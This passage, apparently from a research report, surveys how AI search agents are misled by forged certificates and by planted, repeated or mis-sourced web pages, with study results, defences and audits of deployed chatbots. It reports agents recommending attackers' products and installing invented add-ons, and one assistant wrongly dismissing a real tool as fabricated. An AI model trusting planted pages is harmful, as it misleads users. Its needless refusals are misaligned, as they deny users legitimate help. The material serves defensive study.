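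Most other software had no such protection. Helme lists curl, Python, Node.js, Go, Java and git among the many programs that by default trust a list of CAs stored on disk and check neither CT logs nor revocations. These programs would have accepted a forged certificate, and revoking the intermediates didn't protect them. Each program needed a new list or a new version. Many developers shipped updates within days, but the tools built into macOS may still have accepted the certificates on 2 November. The original intermediates don't expire until April 2040, so a machine that nobody updates could keep trusting them for years.

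An agent's protection depends on the software it uses to fetch pages. An agent that controls an ordinary, up-to-date browser should get the browser's protection, as long as its developer left the updates and log checks switched on. An agent that writes its own code will often fetch pages with Python, Node.js or curl. An agent that uses a search company's tool depends on whatever that company's crawler checks, which outsiders usually can't see. Many agents were probably less protected than the people using them, though this is an inference from how developers commonly build agents, not a test result.

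The danger is limited, because a forged certificate is useless unless the attacker can also intercept the connection, for example by controlling a Wi-Fi router or an internet provider. Writing a fake blog post about a heater is far easier, but impersonating the regulator would be more effective, since an agent that finds a recall on the regulator's page has good reason to stop searching. An agent setting up software could also have run an attacker's code, because many installers download a script and run it without checking any other signature.

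Nobody can tell whether attackers used the weak keys against these programs before October 2026, because such an attack would have left no entry in the logs. Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) covers later attempts to exploit the keys, and AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026) gives the figures for one week. In about 160 of the attempts, the certificate was for a different name from the one requested. These are counts of connection attempts, not attackers or victims, and some attempts may have come from researchers testing whether software was still vulnerable.

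### Repeated failure or working enforcement?

| CA | Who noticed | Time before outsiders noticed | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | A Gmail user in Iran | 7 weeks | Gmail users in Iran |
| Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom, NetLock | Browser makers and volunteers reading incident reports | Months to years | None |
| Fina | Someone on a mailing list | About 18 months | None |
| eMudhra | An independent researcher | 18 months | None |

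Critics can point out that the list is only as safe as its weakest member. Suppose 100 organisations can each vouch for any website, and each has a 0.5% chance of a serious failure in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure that year is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{100} \approx 39\%$$

With 20 organisations it would be about 10%. (The 0.5% is invented.) Critics can also say that the official checks keep missing failures. Auditors didn't catch the problems at DigiNotar or eMudhra, and the evidence against both Fina and eMudhra was public the whole time.

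Defenders can reply that critics know about these failures because the system makes CAs and browser makers document them. CAs also face a real threat of removal. Google announced in 2017 that it would remove Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, and finished doing so the following year. The safeguards have also improved. A stolen signature exposed Iranians' email in 2011, but a far worse failure in 2026, which let anyone in the world forge certificates, apparently harmed nobody using a major browser.

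The record supports the defenders on how quickly a bad authority can be removed, but it supports the critics on how long a problem can go unnoticed. Mozilla took less than three hours to act on proof that had been available for 18 months. More public data would not have shortened the delay, because the certificates were already public and nobody responsible for checking them had run the right test. The defenders' best evidence also applies mainly to browsers. An agent that fetches pages with an ordinary programming library relies on the hundred or so authorities but lacks most of the policing unless its developer adds it.

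### Could the same tools police raters of truthfulness?

Browser makers could act on Wayne's report within hours because his signatures were proof. Nobody can prove that quickly that a newspaper with a NewsGuard score of 80 should have a score of 60. But three of the tools (public logs, incident reports and removal) don't depend on that kind of proof.

Wikipedia comes closest to keeping a public log, since anyone can read the discussion behind a source's rating and see when editors changed it. NewsGuard publishes its criteria and posts complaints from publishers, but it sells access to its ratings and keeps the record itself. A private allow-list may have no public record.

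A log of ratings would also be harder to police than a log of certificates. A bank has good reason to object to a false certificate in its name. A publisher will object to a score that is too low, but it has no reason to report one that is too high. The high score harms readers who believe a false story, and they may never find out. Rival publishers might complain, but they have an interest in the outcome too.

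Nobody can force a rating company to publish an incident report when it gets a site badly wrong. The closest thing to such oversight is probably the International Fact-Checking Network, which has outside assessors examine fact-checking organisations, publishes the assessments, and can withdraw its approval. The assessors mainly look at practices such as disclosing funding and correcting errors. This is useful, but an organisation can follow good procedures and still reach a wrong verdict, just as the CA eMudhra could pass two audits with a private key of 4.

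Any developer can easily stop using a rater. But there is no shared list of approved raters with published conditions for staying on it, so one developer's decision needn't affect anyone else. A rater that loses a customer also doesn't have to explain itself in public.

A developer could also ask a rater to publish every score with its date in a log that nobody can secretly alter, before anyone knows which of the rated sites' disputed stories are true. Outsiders could later use the stories with clear outcomes, such as product recalls, to calculate how often sites with each score had been right. This would catch a rater that gave high scores to sites that kept inventing recalls, though it wouldn't settle whether an opinion column is misleading.

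The heater regulator's most likely mistake is leaving out a recall. Certificate Transparency can't detect this kind of omission, because it works by revealing certificates that shouldn't exist. To measure omissions, someone would have to keep dated copies of the regulator's list and compare them with the dates on which manufacturers announced their recalls. An agent could then use the typical delay to decide how much to infer from a missing entry.

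## Can planted or repeated pages mislead an agent?

A planted page is one that somebody publishes so that AI systems will find it and repeat its claims. It can mislead an agent without a forged certificate, because anyone can publish a false recall story on their own site.

Research on planted pages began with RAG systems that answer from a fixed collection of documents. According to *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), PoisonedRAG showed in 2024 that a few planted passages could make such a system give the answer an attacker chose. A browsing agent can search again and open pages the attacker doesn't control, which should make it harder to fool, but many of the agents tested make poor use of this advantage.

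### One false article in first place

In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four artificial webs, each with about 20 invented news, blog, research and conspiracy sites. A language model wrote thousands of linked articles for them from lists of facts, so the researchers knew which claims were true. They made 43% of the sites unreliable and made sure reliable sites didn't publish more often than unreliable ones, so an agent couldn't rely on trusting the busiest sites. They also discarded any question a strong model could answer without searching.

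This left 587 questions. Each model answered every question ten times with normal search results and ten times with one false article added, for 5,870 answers per condition. The false article appeared at the top of the agent's first search results and contained detailed claims written for that question, such as invented statistics or studies. Everything else stayed the same, and the agent could search and read with practically no limit.

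| Model | Correct, normal search | Correct, with false article | Tool calls, normal search | Tool calls, with false article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 | 1.13 |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, hardly ever searched and got almost everything wrong in both conditions, so we can't learn anything about planted pages from their results.

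Someone who notices that two articles disagree should look for a third, but the models hardly searched more with the false article than without it. They also stayed confident. For GPT-5, the false article raised the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 30 to 64 percentage points. If GPT-5 was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell from about 95% to 82%, while its accuracy fell by 47 points.

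People answered 98% of questions correctly with normal results and 93% with the false article. Shah and Ozgur tested them on a small sample of questions from one of the four webs, but the gap between 93% and 18% is far too large for that to explain.

The artificial setting is good for showing cause and effect. The questions and the true articles were identical in both conditions, so the false article must have caused the drop. Nobody could establish this on the live web, where pages and rankings change by the hour. But the experiment can't show how often agents go wrong in practice, because it always gave the false article first place, which a real attacker would have to earn. The invented sites also had no history outside the experiment. An agent couldn't recognise a newspaper's name, check a rating or look up who ran a site, so it lacked much of the evidence that the first, second and fifth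 views rely on. The models also got a plain prompt with no advice about checking sources, and they are all now old.

### Is it the position or the easy answer?

Shah and Ozgur suspect that models treat a high rank as a sign of reliability. But they reported results only for a false article ranked first, so they can't separate the effect of its rank from the effect of its presence.

Other experiments disagree about whether position matters. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six older open-weight models a true passage and a false one, on questions the models could already answer correctly. The models switched to the false answer in 38.1% of cases when the false passage came first, and in 3.9% when it came second. Xiao and Yu also found large effects when they tested result order. But when Chen and colleagues moved planted pages between the top, middle and bottom of Gemini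 3 Flash's search results, position made no significant difference. An agent that sees ten results at once may depend less on their order than a small model that has to reply with a single letter, though one agent is weak evidence for this.

A false page can mislead an agent even without a guaranteed place at the top of the search results. *DRNOISE* (2026) consists of 100 tasks in which no true document states the answer. One task is to find the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time, which requires combining a vendor directory, certificate dates and shipping records. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking document to the collection, in this case a trade review that named the wrong supplier, and let the search tool rank it.

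Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4, from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 88.7% to 1.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. GPT-5.4 found at least one of the true records in every task, but it made only 4.5 searches on average, down from 7.1. It often seems to have stopped searching once it found an answer.

| GPT-5.4's situation | Correct answers, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Its own searches, no false document | 81 |
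| Its own searches, false document present | 12 |
| Same, with a general instruction to verify | 28 |
| Same, with instructions to check summaries against records | 64 or 67, depending on the wording |
| Same, with a true document that states the answer | 63 |
| All the records supplied, false document present | 91 |

When GPT-5.4 had all the records, it nearly always relied on them over the false document. Its main weakness was collecting them. The successful instructions are less impressive than they look, because the researchers knew the false documents were summaries and tailored the instructions to that.

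The apparent source of the false document made some difference. Among the 81 tasks that GPT-5.4 had solved without the document, it switched to the false answer in 84% when the document looked like a trade review, 83% when it looked like an audit report and 54% when it looked like a hedged, anonymous forum post. An agent with good judgement should rarely have preferred the forum post to shipping records.

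These tasks deliberately make the truth hard to find and the falsehood easy to find, so the drops would probably be smaller for a question that an official page answers directly. The heater question is closer to these tasks, because an agent can read a false story about a recall, but the only evidence against it is that the regulator's list has no entry for the heater.

Even true pages can mislead. The shopper's agent might find a genuine recall notice for a heater whose model number differs by one digit. Wang and colleagues tested passages of this kind, which were true but concerned a different year, place or entity. These passages led models to a wrong answer in 29.3% of cases when shown alone, but in only 0.9% when the right passage was there too. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) added such pages to agents' search results, and accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points. On one set of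 questions, the agent Tongyi Deep Research fell from 69.3% to 52.0%, while Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points. The added pages appeared in both agents' results in all 100 runs examined, but Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs and Gemini did so in only two.

### Repeating a weak source

The four blogs raise a different problem. If an agent trusts newspapers and regulators more than bloggers, can bloggers win by repeating themselves?

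Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this with 13 open-weight models. They made 7,440 pairs of small tables about invented subjects, such as people, buildings and products. The tables in each pair disagreed about one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two answers. It saw the tables first without sources, and then with a source attached to each. The sources, also invented, were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users.

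The preference for A's source over B's is the change in the probability that the model gives to answer A:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources shown}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources})$$

Suppose a model chooses answer A over answer B with a probability of 55% when no sources are shown. If this rises to 75% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference for the answer itself. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first table would show no preference for either source.

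The models' combined ranking put government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government and newspapers to both individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. Khan and colleagues had found preferences for particular outlets, whereas these models had never seen the sources before and were responding to the type of source. Favoring some types of source is a sensible default, but a planted page can claim to come from a government agency.

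Next, Schuster and colleagues put a government agency on one side and social media on the other, and repeated the social media table.

| Evidence on the social media side | Average change in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two users' identical tables, shown separately | 33.9 |
| One table attributed to both users | 6.2 |

When the table appeared twice, all 13 models ended up preferring the social media answer, even when the same user had supplied both copies. The models responded strongly to repeated text and only weakly to an additional supporter, which is almost the opposite of what they should have done.

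Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers recorded the probabilities that a frozen copy of the small model Gemma 3 4B gave when nothing was repeated. They then trained another copy to give the same probabilities when one of the tables appeared twice. This doesn't require anyone to decide which sources deserve trust, because the model learns only to keep the preferences it already had.

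The best result comes from Gemma 3 4B alone. Before training, repeating a table with no source shifted the model's preference away from a government agency by 45.9 points. After training, and with a prompt to consider credibility, the shift was 9.55 points, or 79.2% smaller, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. The other models also belong to older families (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo 2), and none of them could reason before answering or search for more evidence.

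### Copies that hide the original

Repeated pages can also push better pages out of the search results an agent sees. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) let agents search 21 million Wikipedia passages for questions that required combining facts from several articles. They added reworded copies of a false claim and left the passage with the right answer in place. Eight copies overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that agents had previously got right.

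With one copy present, the agents retrieved the true passage in 53% to 72% of runs. With eight, they retrieved it in only 20% to 31%. But agents that did retrieve it accepted the false claim about equally often in both cases, 27% to 39% of the time with one copy and 25% to 34% with eight. The additional copies therefore seem to have worked mainly by hiding the evidence, not by making the claim more persuasive. (The runs that still found the true passage may have involved easier questions, which would make the agents look more resistant than they were.)

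The experiment's design made it easy for copies to hide other passages. Each search returned three passages and an agent could search at most four times, so eight copies could fill most of the twelve places. An agent that gets ten results per search can see more passages, but an attacker can also write more pages.

Gemini 3 Flash responded to repetition differently. Chen and colleagues found that showing it several copies of one fake institution's page had no clear effect. But when the planted pages appeared to come from different sources, it recommended the attacker's product 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. An agent that recognises plain copies may still mistake one attacker's websites for independent sources.

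Yang and colleagues also found that ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, can make agents less likely to admit that they don't know, since a wrong guess is not penalized. When the researchers deleted the true passage, one model declined to answer 47% of the time before such training and 3% to 14% afterwards.

Their remedy gives the agent 1 point for a right answer backed by the true passage, 0 for declining when an answer exists, and −*λ* for a wrong answer. If the agent has found the passage and its answer is right with probability *p*, answering has a higher expected reward than declining when

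$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The agent should always guess if *λ* = 0, but if *λ* = 1 it should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Yang and colleagues combined this reward with a bonus for finding the true passage and with practice examples in which an agent searched past the copies. The share of correct answers that eight copies overturned fell to 29% to 31%. The trained agents still found the true passage only 26% to 27% of the time, so they presumably often avoided the false claim by declining to answer. Yang and colleagues trained only small open models, so larger ones might learn to find the passage more often.

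### Recommending what the attacker wants

An agent can read a false page without repeating it, so in a June 2026 study Chen and colleagues measured endorsement, defined as recommending the attacker's product or service to the user. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and gave 13 models real search results in which planted pages replaced the first result or the first three. Each model faced 264 such cases, covering six kinds of manipulation.

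| Model | All six kinds | One fake institution | Fake sites that agree | Fake sites that cite one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 13 | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

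The other three kinds relied on hidden text or misleading search snippets, and hardly ever worked. Hidden text worked on Gemini 3 Flash in 2% of cases when it contained instructions and in 18% when it contained false evidence. This supports the earlier distinction between obeying instructions and believing evidence.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score may partly reflect excessive suspicion. In a separate test, users asked for add-ons to OpenClaw, a real open-source AI assistant. Even with no planted pages in the results, Claude dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe in eight of ten cases. GPT-5.4 mini gave sensible answers in all ten, but when Chen and colleagues planted pages about an add-on that didn't exist, the model recommended the add-on every time and gave the command to install it. GPT-5.5 accepted 16 of 18 invented add-ons in the same situation across three software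 ecosystems. A test that includes only planted pages can't show whether an agent has good judgement or just rejects unfamiliar things.

Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to write the planted pages and judge the answers, and also tested it alongside other models. The results were similar with rewritten pages and with a different judge, but the different judge covered only a sample. They also assumed that the attacker had already reached the top results, so the percentages don't estimate how often this happens to real users.

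### Newer models and warnings

The newest models in any of these tests of planted pages date from around mid-2026. In September, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents on shopping questions in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. They mixed 770 planted pages about invented brands into 72,039 real web pages. Some planted pages only asserted that the brand was good, and others added apparent evidence such as ratings, certificates and user reviews. The figures below are the percentage of cases in which the agent recommended an invented brand after seeing it.

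| Model | Bare claim | Claim with apparent evidence | Bare claim, agent warned | Claim with apparent evidence, agent warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 | 51.6 | 17.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 | 46.8 | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5 | 35.9 | 10.9 | 18.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 60.9 | 34.4 | 39.1 |

The prompt urging caution about manipulated pages helped Kimi K3 a lot but GPT-5.6 Sol very little. The percentages are consistent with only about 60 cases each, so differences of a few points mean little. Bi and colleagues also counted weak recommendations such as "worth considering", which may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.8 did so much worse in their test than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in Chen and colleagues' test.

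The warning made agents look for independent evidence in about 17% of cases, up from 2%. It also added 1.8 tool calls per question and raised the amount of text processed by about a quarter, and all ten models gave slightly less useful answers. Letting a model reason before it answered also helped. With the warning in place, reasoning cut Kimi K3's rate from 30.1% to 21.3% and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B's from 43.3% to 23.5%.

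*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) inserted misleading documents into the material available to research agents. According to Bi and colleagues' summary of the findings, agents may identify a claim as false when they check it specifically but still let it shape the conclusions of a longer piece of research.

There seems to be no comparable test of planted pages on GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Claude 5 models. The closest is Xiao and Yu's experiment, in which Claude Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer if it had opened the right document. This fits the results of *DRNOISE* and *EchoSpec*, where agents had more trouble finding the evidence than weighing it. Newer models may search more thoroughly, but that needs to be tested.

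Nearly all of this research also takes place in settings the researchers control. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies and found none that tested a planted page on a commercial product from start to finish. Commercial products may have filters that these experimental agents lack.

### Defences with a guarantee

A warning may not work against the next attack. Some researchers have instead designed systems that provably resist a limited number of planted pages.

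*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, a method that separates the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and then combines the answers. Suppose there are ten pages, each in its own group, and two are planted. However persuasive the planted pages are, they can change only two of the ten answers. If seven of the other pages support the right answer and one doesn't address the question, the right answer wins by seven votes to two. If the model read all ten pages together, one persuasive page could affect the whole answer.

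The system's drawback is that it discards information. *ReliabilityRAG* reports that RobustRAG is less accurate when nobody is attacking and performs poorly on long answers, because it combines answers by their keywords or by the probabilities of the next words. Separating the pages also stops a model from combining evidence across groups, which is necessary to answer the supplier question in *DRNOISE*.

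ReliabilityRAG is designed to avoid some of this drawback. It gets a separate answer from each page and uses a second model to check which answers contradict each other. It then finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't conflict, choosing higher-ranked pages if there is a tie. The main model reads the pages in that set together. With 20 pages there are about a million sets, which a computer can check quickly.

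The researchers prove that if at most a fifth of the pages are planted and the contradiction checker makes few mistakes, the chance that the chosen set contains a planted page shrinks towards zero as the number of pages grows. With a perfect checker, the method works as long as fewer than half the pages are planted.

Both conditions are hard to meet. In some of Chen and colleagues' tests, three of the ten results were planted, which is more than a fifth. With 20 pages, four of them planted, the proof also holds only if the checker wrongly reports a contradiction between two good pages less than about 3% of the time. The checker the researchers used classified 91% of ordinary test pairs correctly, and 70% of deliberately difficult ones. It may do better on short answers that agree, but the guarantee is weaker in practice than the theorem suggests.

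*PRA-RAG* (2026) calculates an upper limit on how far planted passages can shift the meaning of the result. It also sets a minimum accuracy that the defence must preserve, because a system could otherwise avoid being misled by refusing every question. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) defends the retrieval stage, before the model reads anything. That could matter if copies do harm mainly by hiding the original, because a filter applied after retrieval can't restore a page the search never returned.

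Tools that look for malicious instructions don't help against false facts. In simulated tests by Luo and colleagues, one such tool failed against planted pages that contained no instructions. Labelling each piece of content with its source worked better and didn't make the reports worse, but attackers could get around it by using several websites.

If the recall story were false, ReliabilityRAG would make the wrong choice on the shopper's six pages. The newspaper and the four blogs all report a recall, so they form the largest consistent set, and the system would discard the regulator's page. The regulator's high rank wouldn't prevent this, because rank only breaks ties. Nothing guarantees that fewer than half of the pages are planted, since five of the six may come from one person with a grudge. The regulator's rank would matter only if those five counted as a single source, which would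 create a tie.

For recall questions, a developer can deal with the hidden-original problem more directly by writing code that fetches the regulator's list and the manufacturer's recall page whatever the search returns, so that blogs can't crowd them out. The agent should then treat the newspaper's story as a claim to check against those pages, which is how the successful instructions in *DRNOISE* had agents treat summaries.

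## How often do deployed assistants rely on bad sources?

Laboratory tests can show that a planted page misleads an agent, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Several groups have tried to measure this by auditing chatbots and AI search summaries. Some report failures in a few per cent of cases, and others in about half.

One reason is that the audits count different mistakes. In the heater case, an assistant could rely on a bad source by citing a blog post about a made-up recall. It could misread a good source by citing the regulator's page for something that isn't on it. Or it could make a claim with no source, such as repair advice that appears on none of the pages. An audit designed to catch one of these mistakes will often miss the others.

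### False stories spread by governments

In mid-July 2026, the US public radio network NPR and NewsGuard tested whether AI products would repeat foreign propaganda. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August, NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They asked all 30 questions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all of which had web access.

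NPR counted an answer as a debunk if it corrected the story at the start, analysed the premise or the sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Answers that did only some of this were labelled "muddled" and counted as failures. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When researchers asked the chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six corrected the false premise.

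Meta AI did worse when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in France illegally. It presented the false claim as true and attributed it to the French magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI did mention that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

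NPR also ran the questions through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. For this comparison, an AI answer failed only if it didn't challenge the story at all, and a search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The test favors search engines, because one good link is enough to pass and the user may never open it. However, Yandex may have worsened the search engines' average on the Russian stories.

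The AI summaries that appear above search results debunked the stories more often than not, but left them unchallenged more often than the chatbots or the ordinary results did. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

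Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use, and that many of the failed answers gave useful context and links. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft said it bases its answers on search results and encourages users to check the sources. Google is right that the questions were unusually hard, so the audit doesn't show that chatbots get a quarter of ordinary questions wrong. Google's point about useful context is weaker, since NPR found that search summaries rarely included caveats like Meta AI's.

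The failed questions that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce a summary, and Google said it had updated some answers too. Companies may have fixed their responses to these questions individually, so an auditor who wants to measure progress will need new ones.

### Political sites that look like local news

In September 2026, NewsGuard, which sells labels for news sites, published an audit in Politico of chatbots' answers to election questions. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard asked seven chatbots questions involving 12 partisan sites that resembled local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, but only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

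| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These percentages are based on only 24 answers per chatbot, so small differences don't mean much. ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 17 answers and Grok in seven. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. This may be because more left-leaning material was available, since NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often.

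A partisan site can publish accurate stories, so these percentages don't show how many answers were false. The problem is that readers couldn't tell who was behind the sites. In Alaska, a group called American Independent Media is behind The Alaska Independent, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, which is unrelated to The Alaska Independent, reported on both publications in August, seven weeks before NewsGuard published its audit. An assistant that searched for the owners might well have found that report.

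NPR found a similar network in October. Its sites promoted Democratic candidates for the US House of Representatives, and NPR couldn't identify who ran them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that in NPR's test, ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers about competitive races, or about half. One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, claimed to cover southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about the candidate Sean McCann. When NPR asked which candidates in his district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put McCann first and linked to the Beacon. An agent that opened only one story might see nothing unusual, but the site's list of stories would show that they were all about the same candidate.

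*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting this network. ChatGPT could therefore have avoided relying on it. But Gemini cited partisan sites in 10 of its 24 answers to NewsGuard, so Google doesn't filter out every site of this kind.

### Disinformation sites and fake shops

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, tested whether chat assistants cite sites with poor records on accuracy. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local matters. They asked the public web versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Qwen Chat about each claim in six ways, three as someone checking it and three as someone who believed it. They rated the cited sites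 mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check.

| | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | ChatGPT with GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources cited per chat | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Rated citations that were to low-credibility sites | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Chats citing at least one disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |

The 2% and 15% figures for GPT-5 describe the same chats. An assistant that cites 20 sources has many chances to include a bad one, even if nearly all of its sources are good.

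These claims were prone to misinformation, but each already had a published fact check, which made them easier than new rumours in that respect. About 89% of the ChatGPT chats cited at least one fact-checking site. It made little difference whether the user seemed to believe the claim.

When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, 0.4% of its rated citations were to low-credibility sites, compared with 2.2% when it didn't. The overall average implies that it reasoned in about a tenth of the chats. If ChatGPT chose when to reason, the two groups of chats may have contained different kinds of questions, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

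Shopping questions carry a more immediate risk. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test that the company Podqi published in November. Podqi asked three chatbots ordinary questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy a brand or what its regional websites were. Sites that impersonated real retailers, revived defunct ones or sold knock-offs appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

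Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% included it without comment and 9% warned the shopper against it. If Podqi collected equal numbers of answers from the three chatbots, about 5% of all answers recommended a risky shop. Risky sites appeared more often in answers about smaller brands, probably because there are fewer genuine pages about them.

### Does the cited page support the answer?

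In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) examined how Google uses its sources. They ran 55,393 searches from Google's public lists of trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 14% of all searches and 65% of those phrased as questions. They split 7,491 of the overviews into 98,020 separate facts and used a model to compare each fact with all the pages its overview cited.

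The cited pages supported 89.0% of the facts. The other 11.0%, or about one in nine, failed for different reasons:

- No cited page mentioned the fact (7.0%). One overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were on sale through the company AXS, which none of its sources mentioned.
- A cited page contradicted the fact (2.7%). One overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its sources described a flight around the Moon without entering orbit.
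- The cited pages disagreed with each other (1.4%).

An unsupported fact may still be true, and AXS may well have been selling the tickets. The true rate of unsupported facts may also be lower than measured, because Xu and colleagues couldn't read pages on social media and video sites. If those pages contained the missing support in every overview that cited one, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts had also changed by the time the researchers collected the pages. People who rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts agreed with 98.

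According to NPR, Google responded that its overviews sometimes draw on several pages and on related searches that Google runs in the background. Drawing on several pages can't explain the result, because Xu and colleagues checked each fact against every cited page. Background searches might explain some of it, but readers can't check pages that Google doesn't cite.

Two other studies found much less support. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) asked Google 3,611 questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models 11,200 questions from 28 expert communities on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They used the models through developer interfaces and checked 761,495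 citations.

| | Xu and colleagues | Seo and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | Questions to expert communities | Detailed health questions |
| Unit checked | A single fact | A sentence with a citation | A statement with a citation |
| Checked against | Every page cited in the overview | One cited page at a time | The pages cited for that statement |
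| Not supported | 11.0% | 30.6% | 43.3% |

Much of the gap comes from the method. The statements that Agnoli and colleagues checked averaged about 41 words, so many probably contained several facts. If each fact independently has an 89% chance of being supported, a statement with three facts has a 70% chance of full support (0.89<sup>3</sup>). In Seo and colleagues' test, a sentence that combines information from two pages might fail when checked against either page. The 43.3% is also an estimate, with a plausible range of 31% to 55%, because the researchers corrected for a checking model that was stricter than people.

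The results also depend on the questions asked. Xu and colleagues found 95% support in health, one of their best categories, but they had only 74 health overviews, from short trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues used longer questions, averaging 44 words. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

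A further 20.8% of the statements in the health overviews were factual claims with no citation. Yet overviews without any citations scored about the same on the doctors' criteria for accuracy and completeness as those with citations (40.4% and 39.2%). Where the doctors had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22% of overviews made it. Whether the cited pages supported an overview was also unrelated to its score. One possible explanation is that Gemini mostly answers from its training and then finds pages to cite. If so, giving it better sources would do little to make its answers more accurate.

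Seo and colleagues also judged whether each source was a suitable type for the question, and 27.1% of citations failed. For example, a personal blog might be fine for a cooking question but not for a medical one. Because they judged the type of page and not its accuracy, an excellent blog by a retired electrician could fail.

| | Unsuitable source | Source doesn't support the sentence |
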